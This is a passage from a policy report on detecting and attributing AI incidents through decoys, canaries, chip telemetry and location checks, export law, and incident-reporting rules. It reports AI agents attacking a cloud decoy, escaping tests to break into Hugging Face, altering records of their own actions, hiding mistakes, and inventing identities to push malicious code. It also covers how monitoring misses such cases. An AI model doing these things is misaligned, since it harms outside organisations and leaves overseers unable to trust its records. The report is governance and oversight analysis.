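That was in the winter of 2024–25. The best public case since then comes from Amazon Web Services, which runs tens of thousands of decoys and published its findings on 3 December 2026. *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) describes one decoy that posed as a server giving AI agents access to outside tools. The visitor asked for the list of tools, read the descriptions, and 348 milliseconds later picked the one that handed out fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within another ten seconds, then performed 94 actions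 in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without a syntax error.

Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. A script could have matched its speed but could not have used unfamiliar tools, and Amazon had invented these tools for the decoy (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). The visitor also tried five ways of getting data out, changing its approach after failures, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed tactics. The choice of the first tool is perhaps the weakest of these clues, because a simple program could search the descriptions for the word "credentials". The changes of approach are harder to explain without an AI model.

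Signs of AI activity can be misleading, as a case from the same year shows. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting canary credentials, which look like keys to a cloud account and send an alert when anyone tries them. Over six days, visitors stole 53 of them and tried to use them within ten seconds on a service that rents out AI models. The visitors identified themselves as AI companies' web crawlers, including GrokBot and ClaudeBot, but the names were false, and hrbrmstr attributed all the visits to one operator running one script.

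Hidden instructions have become a less reliable test as models have learned to reject them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that require visitors to supply information instead. To get a deployment key, for example, a visitor has to name its model and write a short note justifying the request. The researchers compare the note's style with samples from known models and look for traces of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, such as how long it waits for a slow reply. In their tests, these methods identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When they told agents to hide their identity, the model names the agents gave became useless, but their writing still helped identify them. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so accuracy against real attackers could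 be lower.

### What a match proves

The name an attacking agent gives for its model is poor evidence of which model is behind the attack. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, models gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired Claude model at least once. A defender who believed the names would have blamed Anthropic for attacks by competitors' models. The researchers suggest that these names may be common in training data or may be traces of distillation.

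Identifying the model doesn't identify the person or company running it, since anyone can rent a commercial model or download an open one. A visit to a decoy may also come from indiscriminate scanning rather than a targeted attack. According to Antipov, the median time before the first attempted attack on one of Amazon's new AI decoys has fallen to 107 minutes, from 19.5 hours in 2024. With so much scanning, a single visit to a decoy on the public internet is unremarkable, but a visit to one inside a closed test network would be notable.

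A model may have learned a canary number from a copy of the training data that somebody posted online, even when an exposure of 29.9 bits rules out coincidence for practical purposes. Watermarks have the same weakness. People publish chatbots' answers online, so a developer can train on marked text without contacting the company that marked it.

The planter therefore has to show that the canary was secret. If the planter deposited a hash of the canary with a third party before the other side began training, that would prove the planter didn't invent the canary after seeing the results. It would not prove that the data never leaked, or that the planter didn't slip the canary into the other side's data to manufacture a case. To check for either, an outsider would want records of where every copy went.

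### Accusations against Chinese developers

In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of copying American models to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a much longer accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, often using resellers that hide where a request comes from. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list which models the companies copied from, roughly when, and which skills they were after, but include no account records, prompts or test results that an outsider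 could check.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek might have used data from the newer models in later updates of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. This doesn't refute the accusation, but others could correct such mistakes if the evidence were published.

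China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. On 30 September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a separate accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot. Anthropic has attributed campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

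The agencies advise American companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Such records can show who asked the questions, but the accuser holds them, and they can't show how the answers were used. A watermark could connect the answers to the finished model. Several of the accused companies publish the weights of some of their models, so a neutral laboratory with the watermark key could test those models without the companies' permission. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot mention no such test. Even a clear result would establish only whether a model had trained on the watermarked answers, and part of the Chinese reply is that there is nothing wrong with such training.

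### Could a canary expose a hidden incident?

Canary research has mainly aimed to protect privacy, keep tests valid, defend copyright and study attackers. The main designs for verification between states, including Shavit's snapshots and Cankaya's network taps, take their evidence from chips and data traffic rather than from canaries. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed canaries specifically to expose an AI incident that a state is concealing.

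Canaries in training data would work poorly for that purpose. They could show that a state had trained a model on stolen files, but a break-in during a test leaves no trace in the model's weights unless the developer later trains it on the test transcripts.

Decoys are more promising for incidents that reach other people's systems. OpenAI's agents collected Hugging Face credentials in July 2026. If some of those credentials had been canaries, Hugging Face could have received an alert as soon as the agents tried them. It noticed the break-in within days anyway, but it didn't know which developer was responsible. An alert would have identified OpenAI only if the agents' network address led back to the company.

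An incident that stays inside the operator's own network would never touch an outsider's decoy. For an outside body to detect it that way, the operator would have to allow decoys inside its test environment and let that body receive the alerts. If an outside body had also received the two alerts that OpenAI's monitoring raised before the Hugging Face break-in, it could at least have asked why the evaluations went ahead.

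## Telemetry sent from chips to their maker or a government

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects telemetry from inside other companies' AI data centres. Telemetry is measurements that a device automatically sends to someone elsewhere. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, while flexHEG and Cankaya's gateway are still mostly designs. Nvidia introduced it as a maintenance tool and now also promotes it as a defence against chip smuggling. The service gives someone other than the operator a record of how busy the chips were, though neither maintenance nor smuggling has much to do with AI incidents.

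### What the chips report

To use the service, a customer installs a small monitoring program, called a host agent (not an AI agent), on each server. The program reads the chips' sensors and counters and sends the results to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can check what the program collects, and describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change the server's settings. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer sets a different period.

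Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data item by item. Some items describe the server and rarely change, such as each chip's serial number, the firmware version, the time of the last restart, and the server's public and private IP addresses, which identify it on a network. The rest are repeated readings of temperature, power, energy, memory use, hardware errors and data traffic between chips. One reading is the share of time that a chip's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work, were active.

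The tensor-core reading could improve the estimates that Avellar and Grunewald want cloud providers to make. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second ran for 30 days, and the total depended on a guess about utilisation. If the tensor cores were active only 30% of the time, they can't have performed more than 30% of the maximum, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would put the job below the EU's threshold, provided it used the number format the peak applies to. With a reading of 45%, the upper limit would exceed the threshold, but the actual total could still be below it, because tensor cores can be active without working at full speed.

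The list contains no prompts, answers, program code, training data or model weights, so an analyst could not use the readings to tell an attack from harmless work. Readings from a current probe have the same limitation.

### What Nvidia can confirm about a chip

On newer chips, the host agent also requests an attestation of the firmware and configuration and forwards it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it.

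Only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation support attestation in Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can use Fleet Intelligence but without attestation, although the H100 can produce attestations for confidential computing. Nvidia therefore has to rely on software on the owner's server to report a Hopper chip's identity.

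A pass shows that a chip is genuine and runs the firmware Nvidia expects. It doesn't verify the temperature and utilisation readings, which the host agent collects separately. Nvidia also decides which chips pass, so a state that distrusts Nvidia would have little reason to trust the result.

### From an optional tool to a condition for some customers

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and wrote about energy budgets, overheating and failing parts. It also said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest reported the software's general release in May 2026, free to owners of supported chips.

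On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The passage on Fleet Intelligence includes no start date, no definition of a neocloud and no consequences for a provider that refuses. Nvidia will continue to check some customers' sites in person.

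The requirement leaves out American cloud companies and any developer that runs its own data centres. 100,000 chips is a lot for a tool that became generally available in May, but a frontier developer might use about that many for a single training run.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the software's purpose more directly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". But he also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

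The software reports only from servers where somebody has installed it, so a chip missing from its data may have been smuggled, broken or never enrolled. Tom's Hardware noted in 2025 that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off a chip it found in the wrong country, though the data might help trace how the chip got there.

### How a timed signal limits where a chip can be

Nvidia's technical documents give little detail about how Fleet Intelligence would verify location. The list of data it collects includes IP addresses but no other location data. Customers can group their servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country, but they assign the servers themselves, so a zone shows only where the customer claims the servers are.

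Reuters described a more independent method in December 2025. The software measures how long signals take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers to infer the chip's country or region, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report. The Decoder reported that the method would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. TechInformed reported that Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations.

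The timing sets a physical limit on distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server sends a chip a new random number, and the chip digitally signs the number and sends it back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have spent more than an average of 5 milliseconds travelling each way. The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the server. The general rule is:

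maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

As in an attestation, the new random number rules out a reply prepared in advance. The digital signature rules out a reply from a different computer closer to the server.

| Round trip | Chip must be within | Limit if the signal travelled only through optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
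| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |

Real networks are slower than this, so the limits are looser. Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond. Cables rarely follow a straight line, busy routers delay data, and the chip takes time to compute its digital signature. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the server along a 600 km cable. The signal spends 6 milliseconds in the cable there and back, and the routers and the chip add 4. The round trip takes 10 milliseconds, so the server can establish only that the chip is within 1,500 km, a circle with about 14 times the area of one with a 400 km radius.

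A Verifier could get a better estimate by assuming that the signal travelled through fibre and subtracting the usual delays. Internet location services work roughly this way, and the method is good enough for an honest customer. But the estimate no longer proves anything, because the assumptions may be wrong. For example, the signal may have travelled by radio, at almost the full speed of light.

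Delays can make a chip seem further from the server than it is, but never closer. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. The slower the reply, the larger the area the chip could be in, and once the round trip exceeds about 133 milliseconds, it could be anywhere on Earth.

How useful a fast reply is to an export inspector depends on geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. That would be difficult unless the server was in or very near the data centre it was checking. Using several servers would help, because the chip has to be within the distance limit for each of them.

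### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking where their advanced AI chips end up. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would decide which checks to require, choosing mainly among inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips. An inspector can count the chips at the approved site but can't be there every day. A company attestation here is a legal statement, not one digitally signed by hardware, so it is only as reliable as the company and its fear of prosecution. A location signal could provide a check every time a chip comes online, within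 the limits of timing.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the law taking effect, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has diverted it. Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there were signs of tampering. This would give tamper evidence legal weight, since somebody would have to report it.

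Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though it could decide not to require them. If the law took effect in December 2026 on those terms, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the "periodic" audits the text calls for need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare. Shavit's design avoids this by having the Verifier choose chips at random.

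The law would not create a large inspectorate either. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Their work would include writing rules, processing licences and preparing reports for Congress. The estimate mentions no government inspectors, so exporters or their customers would presumably have to arrange most of the audits.

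### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

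Foster wants the bill to pass and is describing a private conversation, so the account would be weak evidence by itself. But later that month Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use software that it says can verify location. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a belief that tracking is infeasible.

The association's objection that the technology is untested is stronger. Nvidia's user guide and data list give no accuracy figures for location, and inferring a chip's country from signal delays is easier than proving it in a dispute. However, the committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Inspections are clearly feasible, since Nvidia already checks customers' sites. The objection therefore applies mainly to location signals, which Commerce would not have to choose.

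Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before a chip could connect. This resembles the licensing that Baker and colleagues considered for workload certificates. It raises the same worry about who can switch off another country's data centres, whereas Fleet Intelligence can only observe chips.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill before Huang's hearing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it included new requirements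 for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. Some details may differ from the March version. The previous year, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure removed from the defence bill, but The Business Times expected this one to pass.

### What telemetry could add after an incident

Tracking a chip shows where it is, but an investigator of an AI incident needs to know what the models running on it did. Even a perfect location check would have raised no alarm during the Hugging Face break-in. The rules would also have largely missed the companies involved, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are American. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, and Nvidia's requirement covers foreign neoclouds.

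The readings on utilisation and energy would be more useful. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations for two days in early July. If those evaluations had run on chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and OpenAI had given the chips no other work during the pause, an investigator could see whether the chips had gone idle. But developers often move chips from one job to another, and telemetry would not show whether busy chips were running the evaluations or something harmless.

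Telemetry also stores a copy of the chips' readings outside the operator's building. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case altered the records of their own actions. An agent with full control of a server might also be able to interfere with its monitoring software, but it couldn't reach readings that Nvidia had already received unless it also had access to the customer's Nvidia account. The default storage period of 365 days would have covered Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August. The readings would have shown that the chips were busy in January, but not that Claude had entered another organisation's systems.

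Telemetry might reveal an emergency shutdown as it happened. If an operator lost control of a model and switched off a whole cluster, thousands of chips would stop sending data within minutes of each other. Nvidia would notice if it was monitoring them, though a power cut or planned maintenance would look much the same. Hardware errors would be even less informative, because the chips usually work normally while the model misbehaves.

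The public IP addresses might help identify who was behind an attack, which Hugging Face could not do by itself in July. If an attack came from an enrolled server's address, Nvidia could match the address in the victim's logs to one of its customers. But agents often run their tools on computers separate from the chips that run the model, and many machines may share one public address. The match would also point to the server's operator, which may be a cloud company rather than its client.

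In each of these cases, Nvidia is the outsider with the evidence. It collects the data to maintain chips and help customers with export audits, and has announced no plans to search the data for signs of AI incidents. BIS would see what customers produce for an audit, and other governments might see nothing.

Location records may be most useful as a starting point for other kinds of verification. Shavit's inspectors need a register of chips to choose from, and network taps are useful only at sites the Verifier knows about. Under the committee's text, Commerce could keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would still omit chips that never left the United States, so a foreign Verifier would need a separate register for those.

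## Laws that require developers to keep logs and report incidents

A government can also order developers to keep records, which requires no new chips or data centre equipment. Such a law can impose up to three duties: to record what an AI system did, to store the record so that later changes are detectable, and to hand it over or report what it contains. A company can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the others. For example, it may keep a complete log but never share it, or send the regulator a timely report based on a file that somebody edited the day before.

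Existing laws deal mostly with recording and reporting. They have much less to say about tamper evidence.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duty covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, border control and the safety parts of some regulated products. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use.

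The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

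The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for the same minimum period. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Neither article mentions tamper evidence. A company could apparently comply by keeping its log in an ordinary file. Its administrators could rewrite that file, and so could an agent that had gained administrator-level control. Depositing a daily hash of the log with the regulator would expose later changes.

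These duties were to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The reasons given were late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

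Six months is also shorter than the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident. The same regulation gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, five years to penalise an infringement, but the logs need not exist for most of that time.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The Act defines a serious incident by its harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the four categories:

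- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The incident must result directly or indirectly from an AI system, and a near miss doesn't count.

The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the user, becomes aware of the incident. Providers can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

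The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This is the closest the article comes to protecting evidence, though the rule does not cover the logs, and the provider does not need the authorities' permission to make the change.

The legislators did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear who has to report before then. Official guidance that might have settled the question was due in August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 changes.

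For the companies behind the 2026 incidents, the more important duty is the one on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model above its 10^25 FLOP threshold. These developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. This duty has applied since August 2025. The dates in *Article 113* imply that the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. That was about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

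Article 55 doesn't specify how many days developers have to report an incident or how long they must keep records. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, specifies both. Its reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also agree to keep their documentation of known incidents for at least five years, but this commitment doesn't cover transcripts that nobody has read.

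The Code also commits developers to monitoring their models after release. Neither the Code nor the Act specifies how developers should analyse the data they collect, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

The July 2026 regulation gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. It can inspect the company's premises, copy records and seal them during the inspection. A company that refuses risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

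These powers could preserve a great deal of evidence, but only once the office knows enough to ask for it. An order can't recover a deleted log or show that someone had already edited a surviving one. The office can enter only premises inside the EU, so it would often have to rely on what American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic send it.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's four kinds of incident, which in outline are:

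- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last category does not require actual harm, which makes it broader than anything in the EU definition. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception.

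New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to extreme harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopts California's definition instead. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, the deadline for reporting an incident was 72 hours.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. China relies on its general cybersecurity rules. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. A break-in by a person or an AI agent could count, but the operator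 of the damaged network would normally be the one to report it. A model deceiving its developer without damaging anything would probably not count.

| Rules | Who holds the record | Minimum storage | Tamper evidence required? | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider and user | 6 months for logs | No | National authority or AI Office, in 2 to 15 days |
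| EU, systemic-risk models | Developer | None in the Act; 5 years for incident files under the Code | No | AI Office, without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | None for logs | No | State emergency office, in 15 days; an appropriate authority in 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | None for logs | No | State authorities, in 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Network operator | 6 months for network logs | Not in the log-retention rule | Chinese authorities, in 1 to 4 hours |

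The US federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will cover logs. If they don't, auditors may have to work with whatever records each company keeps.

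### Would the 2026 incidents have counted?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a borderline case under the EU definition. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The break-in could qualify if the agents exposed personal data in breach of fundamental rights, or if damage to computer systems counts as serious harm to property. The German wiki is a weaker case, since the harm was mainly a lot of spam that a moderator had to delete. The models that hid mistakes or invented data during training harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so they almost certainly fall outside the definition.

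The Act also may not have applied at all. It exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal research model, and lawyers could argue about whether a test that accidentally reached the real internet counts as testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about the wiki, so uncertainty about the law doesn't always stop a company from reporting.

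SB 53's criteria look harder to meet. None of the incidents caused a death or injury, which rules out two of the law's four categories of reportable incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and nothing in 2026 came close to that.

The remaining possibility is deception. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case altered the records of their own actions. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides that the risk was small, the state may never learn of the case.

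Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside SB 53. They caution that whether a particular incident meets the law's thresholds needs a separate legal analysis. Theirs is a criminology study, and no court decision supports their interpretation, but their reading fits the law's wording.

Suppose that every incident had counted. A 15-day deadline would still have made little difference to most of them:

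| Incident | Developer recognised it | Deadline after 15 days | Developer or press made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 20 July | 4 August | 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents | 24 July | 8 August | 30 July |
| German wiki | 22 June, if the researchers' inference is right | 7 July | 4 September |

Only the deadline for the wiki case falls before publication, and only if OpenAI staff did find the agents in June. For Anthropic's January incident, the deadline period would have started in August, when the company found it. Like OpenAI's voluntary timetable, a legal deadline does not make companies look for incidents sooner.

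Companies can take months to find an incident because they don't read all the logs they store. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI has since said that reviewing the petabytes of logs from its agents will take months. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

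### The argument over narrow definitions

The practical case for a narrow definition is that regulators can read only a limited number of reports. If a law had required a report on every transcript that looked suspicious in Anthropic's widened search, the regulator would have received 9.2 million reports containing little of value. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff have to check a growing number of alerts.

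Companies that face fines also need to know what they must report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the threshold for serious incidents is already hard to apply consistently. A definition that included near misses would create many more borderline cases, because almost any error might have led to harm in other circumstances.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents can rise because people use AI more or report more incidents, even if each use is no riskier than before. An increase in reports would therefore not necessarily show that AI was becoming more dangerous.

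A definition of an incident that requires harm excludes near misses, which could help prevent later harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The 2026 incidents were near misses. They showed that agents could break out of tests and attack real companies, but no one was hurt. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that a good reporting system would count incidents that developers contained as well as those they failed to contain.

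The objections to a broad definition are strong, but most of them concern reporting and are much weaker when applied to recording. A law could require developers to keep a tamper-evident log of near misses, let auditors examine it, and promptly report only severe cases. The regulator would not have to read millions of alerts, and a company could not secretly alter its early warnings after a disaster. Privacy would remain a problem, since the logs may contain users' conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names is not always enough, because researchers have re-identified people in such data.

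### Who else learns of a report

Developers report incidents to government under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither law requires public disclosure of individual reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. California can pass reports to the federal government, and from 2027 its emergency office has to publish an anonymised annual summary. Another country would not learn from either step which developer had lost control of which AI system.

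The EU's rules go further because they pass information between states. A national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. When the AI Office receives the report directly, it must promptly send the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. No other state is guaranteed to receive it, and no provision in these articles sends reports to governments outside the EU. Mengesha and colleagues also found no requirement to combine or publish the reports.

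The EU AI Act is useful to outsiders mainly because it covers foreign companies. An American developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, regardless of what the US government prefers. This requirement is probably the closest thing in current law to a signature that crosses borders, but it only reaches developers that want European customers. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which are among those a rival state would most want to know about.

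Even then, the authority that receives a report may keep it confidential. The Commission confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki only after outsiders had exposed the incident.

Governments can choose to be more open. The UK AI Security Institute tested agents between 25 and 28 July 2026 and published a report on 4 August. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The report also gave the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Neither the EU's rules nor California's required such a report.

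*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report with a largely Chinese writing group, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders, and recommended joint reporting and response. The assessment used public information up to August 2026 and did not cover military AI.

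## Whether states would accept built-in signatures

Under current law, reports of AI incidents go to a developer's own government or to the EU, not to a rival state. A signature that a rival could check would need the consent of the state it might embarrass. Governments have sometimes given that kind of consent. Most agreed that plastic explosives should contain a detectable chemical, and the United States and Russia used to exchange recordings of their missile tests.

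### The marker in plastic explosives

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bombers used Semtex, a plastic explosive from Czechoslovakia. Plastic explosives are soft enough to mould into the casing of a radio, and they give off so little vapour that detectors can easily miss them.

The *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), sponsored by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires manufacturers to make plastic explosives easier to detect. It covers explosives whose main ingredient has a vapour pressure below 10^-4 pascals at 25 °C, about a billionth of atmospheric pressure. Manufacturers must mix in one of three chemicals that evaporate more readily. The minimum amount ranges from 0.2% to 1% of the explosive's mass, depending on the chemical, so a kilogram needs no more than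 10 grams.

The treaty needed 35 ratifications to take effect, including five from states that produce plastic explosives. It took effect in June 1998, more than nine years after the Lockerbie bombing. By April 2010 it had 143 parties, including the United States, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives* (2010).

The treaty gave armed forces generous terms. Civilian owners had three years to use up, mark or destroy their unmarked stocks, while the military and police had fifteen. Explosives already inside shells, grenades and other authorised military devices could stay unmarked permanently. So could explosives that a producer state put into such devices during its first three years under the treaty. The treaty also exempts small quantities for research, training and forensic work.

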